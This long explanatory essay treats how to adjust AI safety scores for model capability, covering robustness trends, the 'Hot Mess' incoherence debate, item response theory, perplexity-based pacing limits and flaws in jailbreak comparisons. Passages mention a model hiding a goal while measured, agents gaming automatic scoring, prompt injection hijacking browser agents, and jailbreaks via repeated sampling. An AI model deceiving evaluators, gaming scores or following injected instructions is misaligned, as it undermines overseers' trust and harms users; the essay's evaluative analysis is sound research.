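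Rates need a scale like this because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. On ordinary percentages, a straight line through the two predictions in the table would predict an accuracy of −9% for a model that scores 30% on the standard test. Halving the model's odds instead gives 18%. The logit scale also stretches the ends of the range. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale it is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. Odds also make the earlier comparison of AlexNet and ResNet-50 less confusing. Corruption divided AlexNet's odds of a right answer by about 4.3 and ResNet-50's by about 4.6, which supports the view that robustness had barely changed.

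A line fits slightly better on a logit or probit scale than on ordinary percentages. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared the three scales for ImageNet models. A line explained 98.4% of the variation on ordinary percentages, 99.6% on the logit scale, and 99.5% on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale but uses the normal curve. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the choice of scale matters most when the models span a wide range of accuracy, as they would in a ranking of weak and strong language models.

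A straight line can fit the data well without describing a general law. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two line segments to accuracies in ordinary percentages, and they fit almost exactly as well as a single line on the probit scale, so the probit scale's good fit may be partly luck. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation is curved even on the probit scale when the data contain spurious correlations, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. An evaluator who fits a straight line to such data will mistake the curve for differences in robustness.

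Taori and colleagues found that few of the techniques meant to make classifiers robust produced any effective robustness on natural photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were only one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend.

They also saw that a technique can raise a model's effective robustness while making it less accurate under the changed conditions. In the invented example, suppose a technique turns a standard model with 90% standard accuracy into Model A. Effective robustness rises from 0 to +8.3 points, but accuracy under the changed conditions falls from 81.8% to 75%. Something similar happened on one test using video frames. Models trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate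 on the test than ordinary ResNet-50 models. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second figure, "relative robustness", which is the change in accuracy under the changed conditions when the technique is applied. They count a technique as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

### When models learn from different data

The next test of effective robustness was CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures with captions and were far above the ImageNet trend. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed this to the training data. Dataset size alone could not explain it, because training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

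Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, then showed that the choice of test used to predict accuracy can change which models look more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the changed condition. The YFCC models looked more robust when the prediction was based on the ImageNet test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was based on a test built from YFCC photographs. Each group scores lower on the test that matches the other group's training data, so a prediction based on that test is too low and makes the group's models look more robust.

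Their remedy was to predict from both tests at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

where x and y are the accuracies on the two home tests. Differences between the groups mostly shrank. In a similar comparison, between ImageNet models and models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on a new test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. CLIP's advantage also diminished.

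Language models differ at least as much in their training data, so the same error could easily occur in safety scores. A model whose developer concentrated on programming may score low on a general knowledge test. If researchers use that score to predict the model's result on a safety test where more capable models do better, the model will look safer than expected just because the knowledge test understates its capability.

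Accuracy also predicts some kinds of robustness in language models. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) tested nine models on six datasets and found that answers become more consistent across test configurations as accuracy approaches its ceiling. Some of this consistency follows from accuracy alone. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly in each of two formats must answer at least 96% correctly in both, so its answers agree on at least that many. At such high accuracy, consistency is weak evidence that reliability has improved separately.

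### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors by type. A model that fails in the same way every time could be pursuing a wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time is more like an unreliable machine. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and used the standard decomposition

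error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

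They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step.

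The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts.

The effect of model size was less clear. The general knowledge questions were grouped by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As models grew, accuracy rose in every group. Error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though this rise was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence rose.

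A higher share doesn't mean more erratic behaviour. Suppose a small and a large model have these errors on the same questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 33% | 60% |

The large model is almost twice as "incoherent" as the small one, even though its variance is 70% lower and its total error 83% lower. Variance makes up a larger share of its error only because squared bias fell even more, by 90%. This share can also fall while a model remains just as biased. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. Averaging ten answers from the small model would reduce its variance to 0.01 and its error-incoherence to about 5%.

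Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, may not be comparable across models of different capability, although Hägele and colleagues describe it that way. In their coding tasks, each automatic check counts as 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a certain check in a share p of its attempts, its average squared error on that check is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is then p, the pass rate. When a model improves from passing every check half the time to passing every check 90% of the time, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 50% to 90%, even though it fails less often. Error-incoherence doesn't always rise with skill, because a model that always passes 95 checks and always fails five has an error-incoherence of zero. It depends on how often a model fails,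 which is largely a matter of capability, and on how the failures are spread over the tasks.

RobertM, a LessWrong user, made a related criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely "incoherent" by the paper's definition, which RobertM did not find reassuring in a very powerful system. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent. RobertM also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small model that repeatedly gets a physics question wrong has a large bias, but it isn't pursuing a bad goal. Finally, RobertM pointed out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest.

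One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, another of them, defended the measure, arguing that if a powerful model's errors were nearly all variance, any wrong goal it pursued would change from one run to the next, which would be safer than a consistent one. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that two of the three main comparisons of intelligence and error-incoherence showed a clear positive relation. But those two were the optimiser experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Only the third tested language models on ordinary questions, and its results were mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation "inconsistent" and say that the measure concerns the kind of error, not its frequency.

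The two sides also disagreed about deception. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM wrote that a model secretly pursuing its own goal could look friendly as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein argued that this behaviour would count as bias, because the model would consistently produce an unwanted result. But a model that answered every test question correctly would have no error to split into bias and variance, so RobertM's point holds for any test the model can recognise.

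In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data behind *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. They also argue that a model's answers can vary without the model being incoherent, because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into positions that contradict each other. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in one narrow way contradicted themselves much more. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only obvious contradictions, so they don't claim that the leading models are fully coherent.

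Their measure is absolute, since it counts contradictions without dividing by the error rate, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A larger model can contradict itself less often even as contradictions make up a larger share of its errors. A single figure for incoherence may still be too coarse. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

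### Where residuals mislead

Effective robustness is a residual, like the scores that compare a city's crime with the level expected for its population. It avoids the errors of simple division, but it measures a model against other models, so it can change when the model doesn't. Suppose a model completes 12% of harmful requests and models of similar capability average 20%. Its residual is −8 points, so it looks safer than similar models. A year later, new models of the same capability that complete fewer harmful requests bring the average down to 10%, and the old model's residual becomes +2 points.

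Real results also shift in this way. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and then correlated scores on R-Judge, the test of spotting unsafe records, with behaviour in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The correlation was +0.41 for 18 models and +0.23 for 25. Taori and colleagues limited this problem by fitting their trend only to models without any special robustness training. Nearly all chat models have had some safety training, so a similar group without it is hard to assemble, and some of the training's effect may be wrongly attributed to capability.

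A residual also contains whatever else the capability score doesn't predict. In *XL-SafetyBench*, ten models averaged 89.2% on a knowledge test in English and 87.7% in Spanish, but attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish. The 1.5-point gap in knowledge is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap in attack success. The rest of the gap could come from the language or from the country the test questions are about, and the data can't separate the two.

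Predictions are least reliable for the most capable models, because there are few models of similar capability to fit the trend to. A trend fitted to weaker models can fail badly for stronger ones, as it does on ImageNet-A, one of the tests that Taori and colleagues used. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level each extra point on the ordinary test brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker models would have predicted near-chance scores for the stronger ones too, so the stronger models would all have appeared exceptionally robust. A safety test built from one model's failures could produce the same abrupt change in the trend.

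When leading models score 98% or 99% on a capability test, the logit scale makes a one-point difference change the prediction as much as a 17-point difference would in the middle of the range. A model with no harmful responses also can't be placed on the scale, because the logit of zero is minus infinity, so the evaluator has to make an arbitrary correction.

A dangerous model can score well even on an accurate residual. Suppose harm rises with capability, and two models each attempt 100 harmful tasks.

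| | Capable model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed | 45 | 4 |
| Completions predicted from capability | 60 | 2 |
| Residual | −15 | +2 |

The capable model is "safe for its capability" and the weak one is not, although the capable model completes 11 times as many harmful tasks. The residual may be fair evidence about the two developers' safety work, but someone deciding which model to release needs the unadjusted figures, 45 and 4. The two-part rule that Taori and colleagues apply to robustness would also work for a safety technique. With the technique applied, the model should do less harm than its capability predicts and less than it did without the technique.

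## Which measure of capability should the adjustment use?

A model's residual depends on which capability score is used to predict its safety. Ren and colleagues built their score from 12 benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues averaged two benchmarks. An evaluator could instead use a model's size, its training compute, a published capability index, the length of the tasks it can finish, or how well it predicts text. These measures can rank the same models differently, so a model may look safer than expected by one measure and less safe than expected by another.

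### Parameters, compute and benchmark averages

The number of parameters limits how much a model can learn, but an evaluator can infer little from it about how well the developer trained the model or how long the model reasons before answering. In DESPITE, DeepSeek's model produced nearly twice as many working plans with the same parameters when it reasoned first. The count can also be ambiguous. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them at each step, so an evaluator could class it as very large or medium-sized. Developers of closed models rarely publish a count.

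Training compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training. It has no ceiling, but its relation to capability changes over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A trend fitted to older models would therefore underestimate what newer ones can do. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. California and New York both use that figure as the threshold for a frontier model in their AI safety laws, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer can also keep a small model's training compute low by training it on a larger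 model's answers, because the total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

An average of benchmark scores measures what a finished model can do, which is closer to what the adjustment needs. But every benchmark has a ceiling. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. That leaves about three points to separate GPT-4.1 from every later model, so an adjustment based on MMLU would hardly change the safety scores of recent models. Developers can also inflate an average by training on questions that resemble the tests. And an average is fair only if every model was given the same tests, which is unusual when the models come from different years.

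### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response theory was made for a similar problem in education, where candidates may sit different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question or test along with the ability of each candidate. Its two-parameter logistic model is the formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities, σ(a(θ − b)), in which θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is called the discrimination. If P is the probability of success, solving for ability gives

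θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

Suppose three models took two tests, but only Model Z took both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | not taken |
| Model Y | not taken | 50% |
| Model Z | 50% | 12% |

Let a be 1 for both tests, and let the difficulty of the easy test be 0. Model Z got half of the easy test right, so its ability is also 0. On the hard test its odds of success were 0.12/0.88, whose logarithm is about −2, so the hard test has a difficulty of 2. Model X's ability is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and Model Y's is 2. Y is more capable than X, although its raw score is 23 points lower. With these values, X would be expected to get about 27% on the hard test and Y about 88% on the easy one. With real data, a program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely.

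Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks in this way. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, notes that the method can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks. Like Ren and colleagues' score, the ECI has no natural zero. The easy test in the example could just as well have had a difficulty of 100. Evaluators can therefore subtract index scores or use them in a regression, but shouldn't divide by them.

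The index keeps working as individual benchmarks saturate, as long as someone adds harder ones. A model that passed every test would have no finite ability estimate, and scores near the top are already more uncertain upward than downward. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval that extends 2.5 points below and 4.4 above, probably because few of the tests were hard enough to show its limits.

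### How long a task can the model finish?

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of four hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it should complete a third of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks.

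Time horizon measures practical skill at long tasks, so it may suit agent-safety tests better than a knowledge score. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an online essay written shortly before GPT-5 came out, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialised knowledge of programming and machine learning. A model could therefore have a short horizon because it lacks that knowledge, even if it can work steadily for hours on other tasks.

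Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the longest one. Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. An agent can also raise its horizon by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring without doing the task.

### OpenAI's case for perplexity

A language model begins its training by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and perplexity measures how good the model has become at it. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

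log-perplexity = average of −ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that average. Suppose a model gave the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve the open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing for over a year. Pachocki argues that benchmarks become less informative over time while perplexity stays informative, and that each large improvement brings abilities that nobody predicted and existing tests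 may not cover. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this company policy on 30 November. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

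### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of Anthropic's models four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, can greatly increase capability without changing the loss. The figures below, which 机器之心 reports in detail, compare loss with AECI scores.

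| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower figures don't mean that Claude predicts text better. The AECI scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public settings. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability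 but no upper bound.

The gain in capability that accompanies a given fall in loss also seems to change over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before, a speedup that roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models. By contrast, 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had begun to fall about 4 to 10 times faster in 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

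Pachocki conceded that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that developers' figures are hard to compare. Pachocki also noted that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same reduction would remove only 17%.

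Loss is easy to manipulate. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives this example and adds that subtler changes, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, may not clearly count as cheating. Kaplan points out that a developer could worsen its loss at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for it, but to lower its index score it would have to make its product worse or lie. Larsen and colleagues still favour limiting perplexity, because they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set and auditors would probably notice flagrant manipulation. They doubt, however, that a limit on pretraining alone would hold back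 progress for long.

An index of what the finished models can do is better than loss for adjusting safety scores, even if loss helps to pace development. Adjusting for loss would treat GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as equally capable, so the effects of a 22-point difference in the index would stay in the residuals.

When harm rises with capability, an adjusted safety score gives developers an incentive to overstate their models' capability, because the same amount of harm compares better with a higher prediction. A limit on capability instead gives them an incentive to understate it. With an adjusted score, training on benchmark questions would improve both a developer's capability score and its safety score.

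Even an accurate index may leave out how a model gained its ability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where flaws in the reward can teach bad behaviour. If he is right, two models with the same index score could pose different risks because one gained its ability mainly from pretraining and the other from reinforcement learning. In four recent Claude models, automated misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This is weak evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests.

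### Propensity as a hidden quantity

Item response theory can also estimate what a model tends to do. In the version that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues developed, success requires a tendency θ within a band from l to u:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

The formula uses a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the band. This choice of a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, and this choice of A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The probability is then about 0.5 at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability.

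In their example, a choice between a guaranteed $10 and two gambles, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. When a = 1, r = 2, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08. A model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so 54% of the time, and a very risk-averse model at 3 does so only 4% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured risk aversion at −1.34 for GPT-4o and −2.79 for Llama 3.2, so these models would choose correctly about 99% and 63% of the time, respectively.

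They tested four propensities:

- preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- introversion or extraversion
- "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge

Each propensity had about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, and another model, GPT-4.1, judged the band for each question. The researchers gave 12 models instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. In most cases the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was at least 0.9, but there were exceptions, such as Nemotron's introversion, where it was only 0.12.

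The more demanding test was whether propensities help predict results on other tasks. One set had 360 reading questions, half of which the passage didn't answer, so a model that tends to answer regardless should do badly. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions each model would get right, and measured its accuracy by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Using 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires, the classifier averaged 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the models had been instructed. Adding the question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised this by 0.016 to 0.019.

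They also used six existing tests not designed to measure propensity, including law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had to predict results on a test it hadn't seen, propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models. When it had already trained on questions from the same test, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Both gains are small and concern correct answers rather than harm. The method also relies on easy questions, which is a problem when the harmful task itself takes skill.

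In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the collection to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions set in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and financial advice. Several of the propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism, bear directly on safety. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 judged each question's band without seeing the one GPT-4o had intended. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Each question tests for an excess in only one direction, so none has a band with limits on both sides. The collection hasn't yet produced a propensity estimate for any AI system.

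### Item response theory on safety tests

Safety tests also have a ceiling problem, because many models now score almost perfectly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks, with "success" meaning a safe response. On a set of 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated "safety ability" ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The wide range partly reflects the logistic scale, on which 95.7% and 99.9% are far apart. A score of 99.9% means one unsafe response in 1,000, so estimates for the best models depend on very few failures.

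The formula can also make testing cheaper. How much a prompt reveals about a model is

information = a² · P · (1 − P)

so a prompt that the model has a 50% chance of handling safely provides about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating prompt that it handles safely 99% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each new prompt according to the model's answers so far. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts, they cut the cost by up to 99.9%, to about six prompts per model, and still ranked models in nearly the same order (ρ above 0.90). Six prompts are enough for a rough ranking but provide almost no evidence about rare failures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses similar methods to detect changes in a model's behaviour from unusual patterns in its answers.

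None of this adjusts for capability. One of the six benchmarks is the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, on which a "safe" response is a wrong answer. A model with high "safety ability" there may simply know little biology. To separate ability from restraint, the formula needs a term for each:

P(completes harmful task) = P(attempts it) · σ(a(θ − b))

An evaluator can estimate θ from harmless tasks, where the model has no reason to hold back. In the invented example of the two agents, the weak agent completed 10% of harmless tasks and 6% of harmful ones, while the strong agent completed 90% and 18%. If both kinds of task are equally hard, the estimated attempt rates are correct, at 60% for the weak agent and 20% for the strong one. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the harmful tasks are one unit easier (with a equal to 1), the strong agent's estimate barely changes,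 from 20% to 19%, but the weak agent's drops from 60% to 26%. Propensity estimates are therefore least reliable for weak models, whose chance of success depends heavily on the exact difficulty.

### Noise, mismatch and safety training

Random error in the capability score makes the adjustment too small. Statisticians call this regression dilution. The fitted slope is, on average, the true slope multiplied by

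reliability = variance of true capability / (variance of true capability + variance of the error)

Suppose harm rises by 2 percentage points for each point on a capability index, and the index has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a panel that ranges from models that run on a laptop to frontier models, true capability might have a standard deviation of 15 points. Reliability is then 225/229, or 98%, and the error hardly matters. Among leading models alone, the standard deviation might be 3, which gives a reliability of 9/13, or 69%, and a fitted slope of about 1.4 instead of 2. Two equally restrained models that are 5 points apart in true capability would differ by 10 points in harm, but the adjustment would remove only about 7, so the stronger model would still look about 3 points more harmful than the weaker one. Averaging four scores with independent errors of this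 size would raise the reliability to 90%.

A more precise index doesn't help if it measures the wrong skill. Suppose two models have the same index score, but the first model's developer concentrated on cybersecurity. The first model completes 80% of harmless hacking exercises and the second completes 40%. Each attempts 25% of harmful hacking requests, so they complete 20% and 10% of those requests. If the index predicts 15% for both, the first model looks 5 points worse than expected and the second looks 5 points better. Dividing each model's completion rate on harmful requests by its rate on the harmless exercises gives 25% for both, which correctly shows that they attempt harmful requests equally often. Where harmless tasks that require the same skills as the harmful ones exist, they are therefore a better basis for adjustment than any general index. An index is more useful for safety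 tests that cover many kinds of harm, or when the evaluator has access only to published scores.

Safety training can also affect the capability score. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and the share of harmful requests it completes falls from 30% to 10%. The model also loses some ordinary biology, so its index score drops by 4 points. If the harmful completion rate usually rises by 2.5 percentage points per index point, the predicted rate falls by 10 percentage points, and the model's residual improves by only 10 although the actual rate fell by 20. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the adjustment. The developer arguably deserves no credit for an accidental loss of skill, but here the developer set out to remove knowledge.

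A model can also lose marks without losing any ability. If it knows 80% of the answers on a biology test but refuses a tenth of the questions because they sound dangerous, it scores 72%. Evaluators can correct this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If safety training reduces the model's actual skill, they need a capability score from before that training. Perplexity helps here because developers measure it before that stage, but it leaves out whatever the model learned from reinforcement learning. Testing a version of the finished model with the same skills training but no safety training would avoid both problems, though usually only the developer can make one.

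## When is a comparison between very different models valid?

Adjusting for capability can only correct scores that measure the same thing in both models. A small model and a frontier model may differ in ways that a capability index doesn't correct for, such as how many attempts the evaluator gave them, how accurately an automated judge scores their answers, and how often they detect that they are being tested.

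### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of the patients who received a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those who received the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rates among all the patients who might receive either treatment. Statisticians call these unknown rates the estimands, and the trial's percentages are estimates of them.

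If the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would be unfair no matter how many patients took part, because the two results would describe different quantities. Even a fair comparison of survival leaves out side effects and cost, so it doesn't settle which treatment is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the scores are meant to estimate can be meaningfully compared. Measurement validity means that each score measures its intended quantity well.

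Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B, which reported success rates of 31% and 89%. For the method that scored 31%, the researchers took one response to each harmful prompt. For the method that scored 89%, they took 392 responses, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

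chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Even if p is only 1%, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the 89% could come mostly from the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain prompts, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with its responses set to be highly random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per prompt, and about 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with around 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but elaborate jailbreaks may work only slightly better than repeating plain prompts.

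Giving every model the same number of attempts means we estimate the same quantity for each, but the ranking can still depend on the number chosen. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each attempt | 100% for 20 prompts, 0% for 80 | 20% for every prompt |
| Success rate with one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate with ten attempts | 20% | 89% |

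The models are equally safe with someone who asks once, but Model B is far less safe with someone who keeps trying.

Developers' reports often fail the coherence condition. In spring 2026, four developers published information about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent use and reported that attackers hijacked its browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. OpenAI covered only connectors, which link a model to other services. Because the other developers didn't publish equivalent figures, readers can't conclude from Anthropic's high figure that its model is worse.

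### Judges that misread answers

Even when the estimands match, the prompts may not measure harm. In that earlier study, a helpful answer counted as a safety failure even if the prompt wasn't clearly harmful. Its 160 "harmful" prompts included "Can you explain the paid subscription model of adult websites?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's rules and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule.

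The judge can also make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two models really succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of both models' answers. If its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks 14 points less safe only because the judge reads its answers differently. An evaluator who has people label a sample of each model's answers can estimate both error rates and correct the score:

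α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. Overall accuracy is not enough to validate a judge. Nor is a high F1 score on R-Judge, which a judge could get by labelling every record unsafe.

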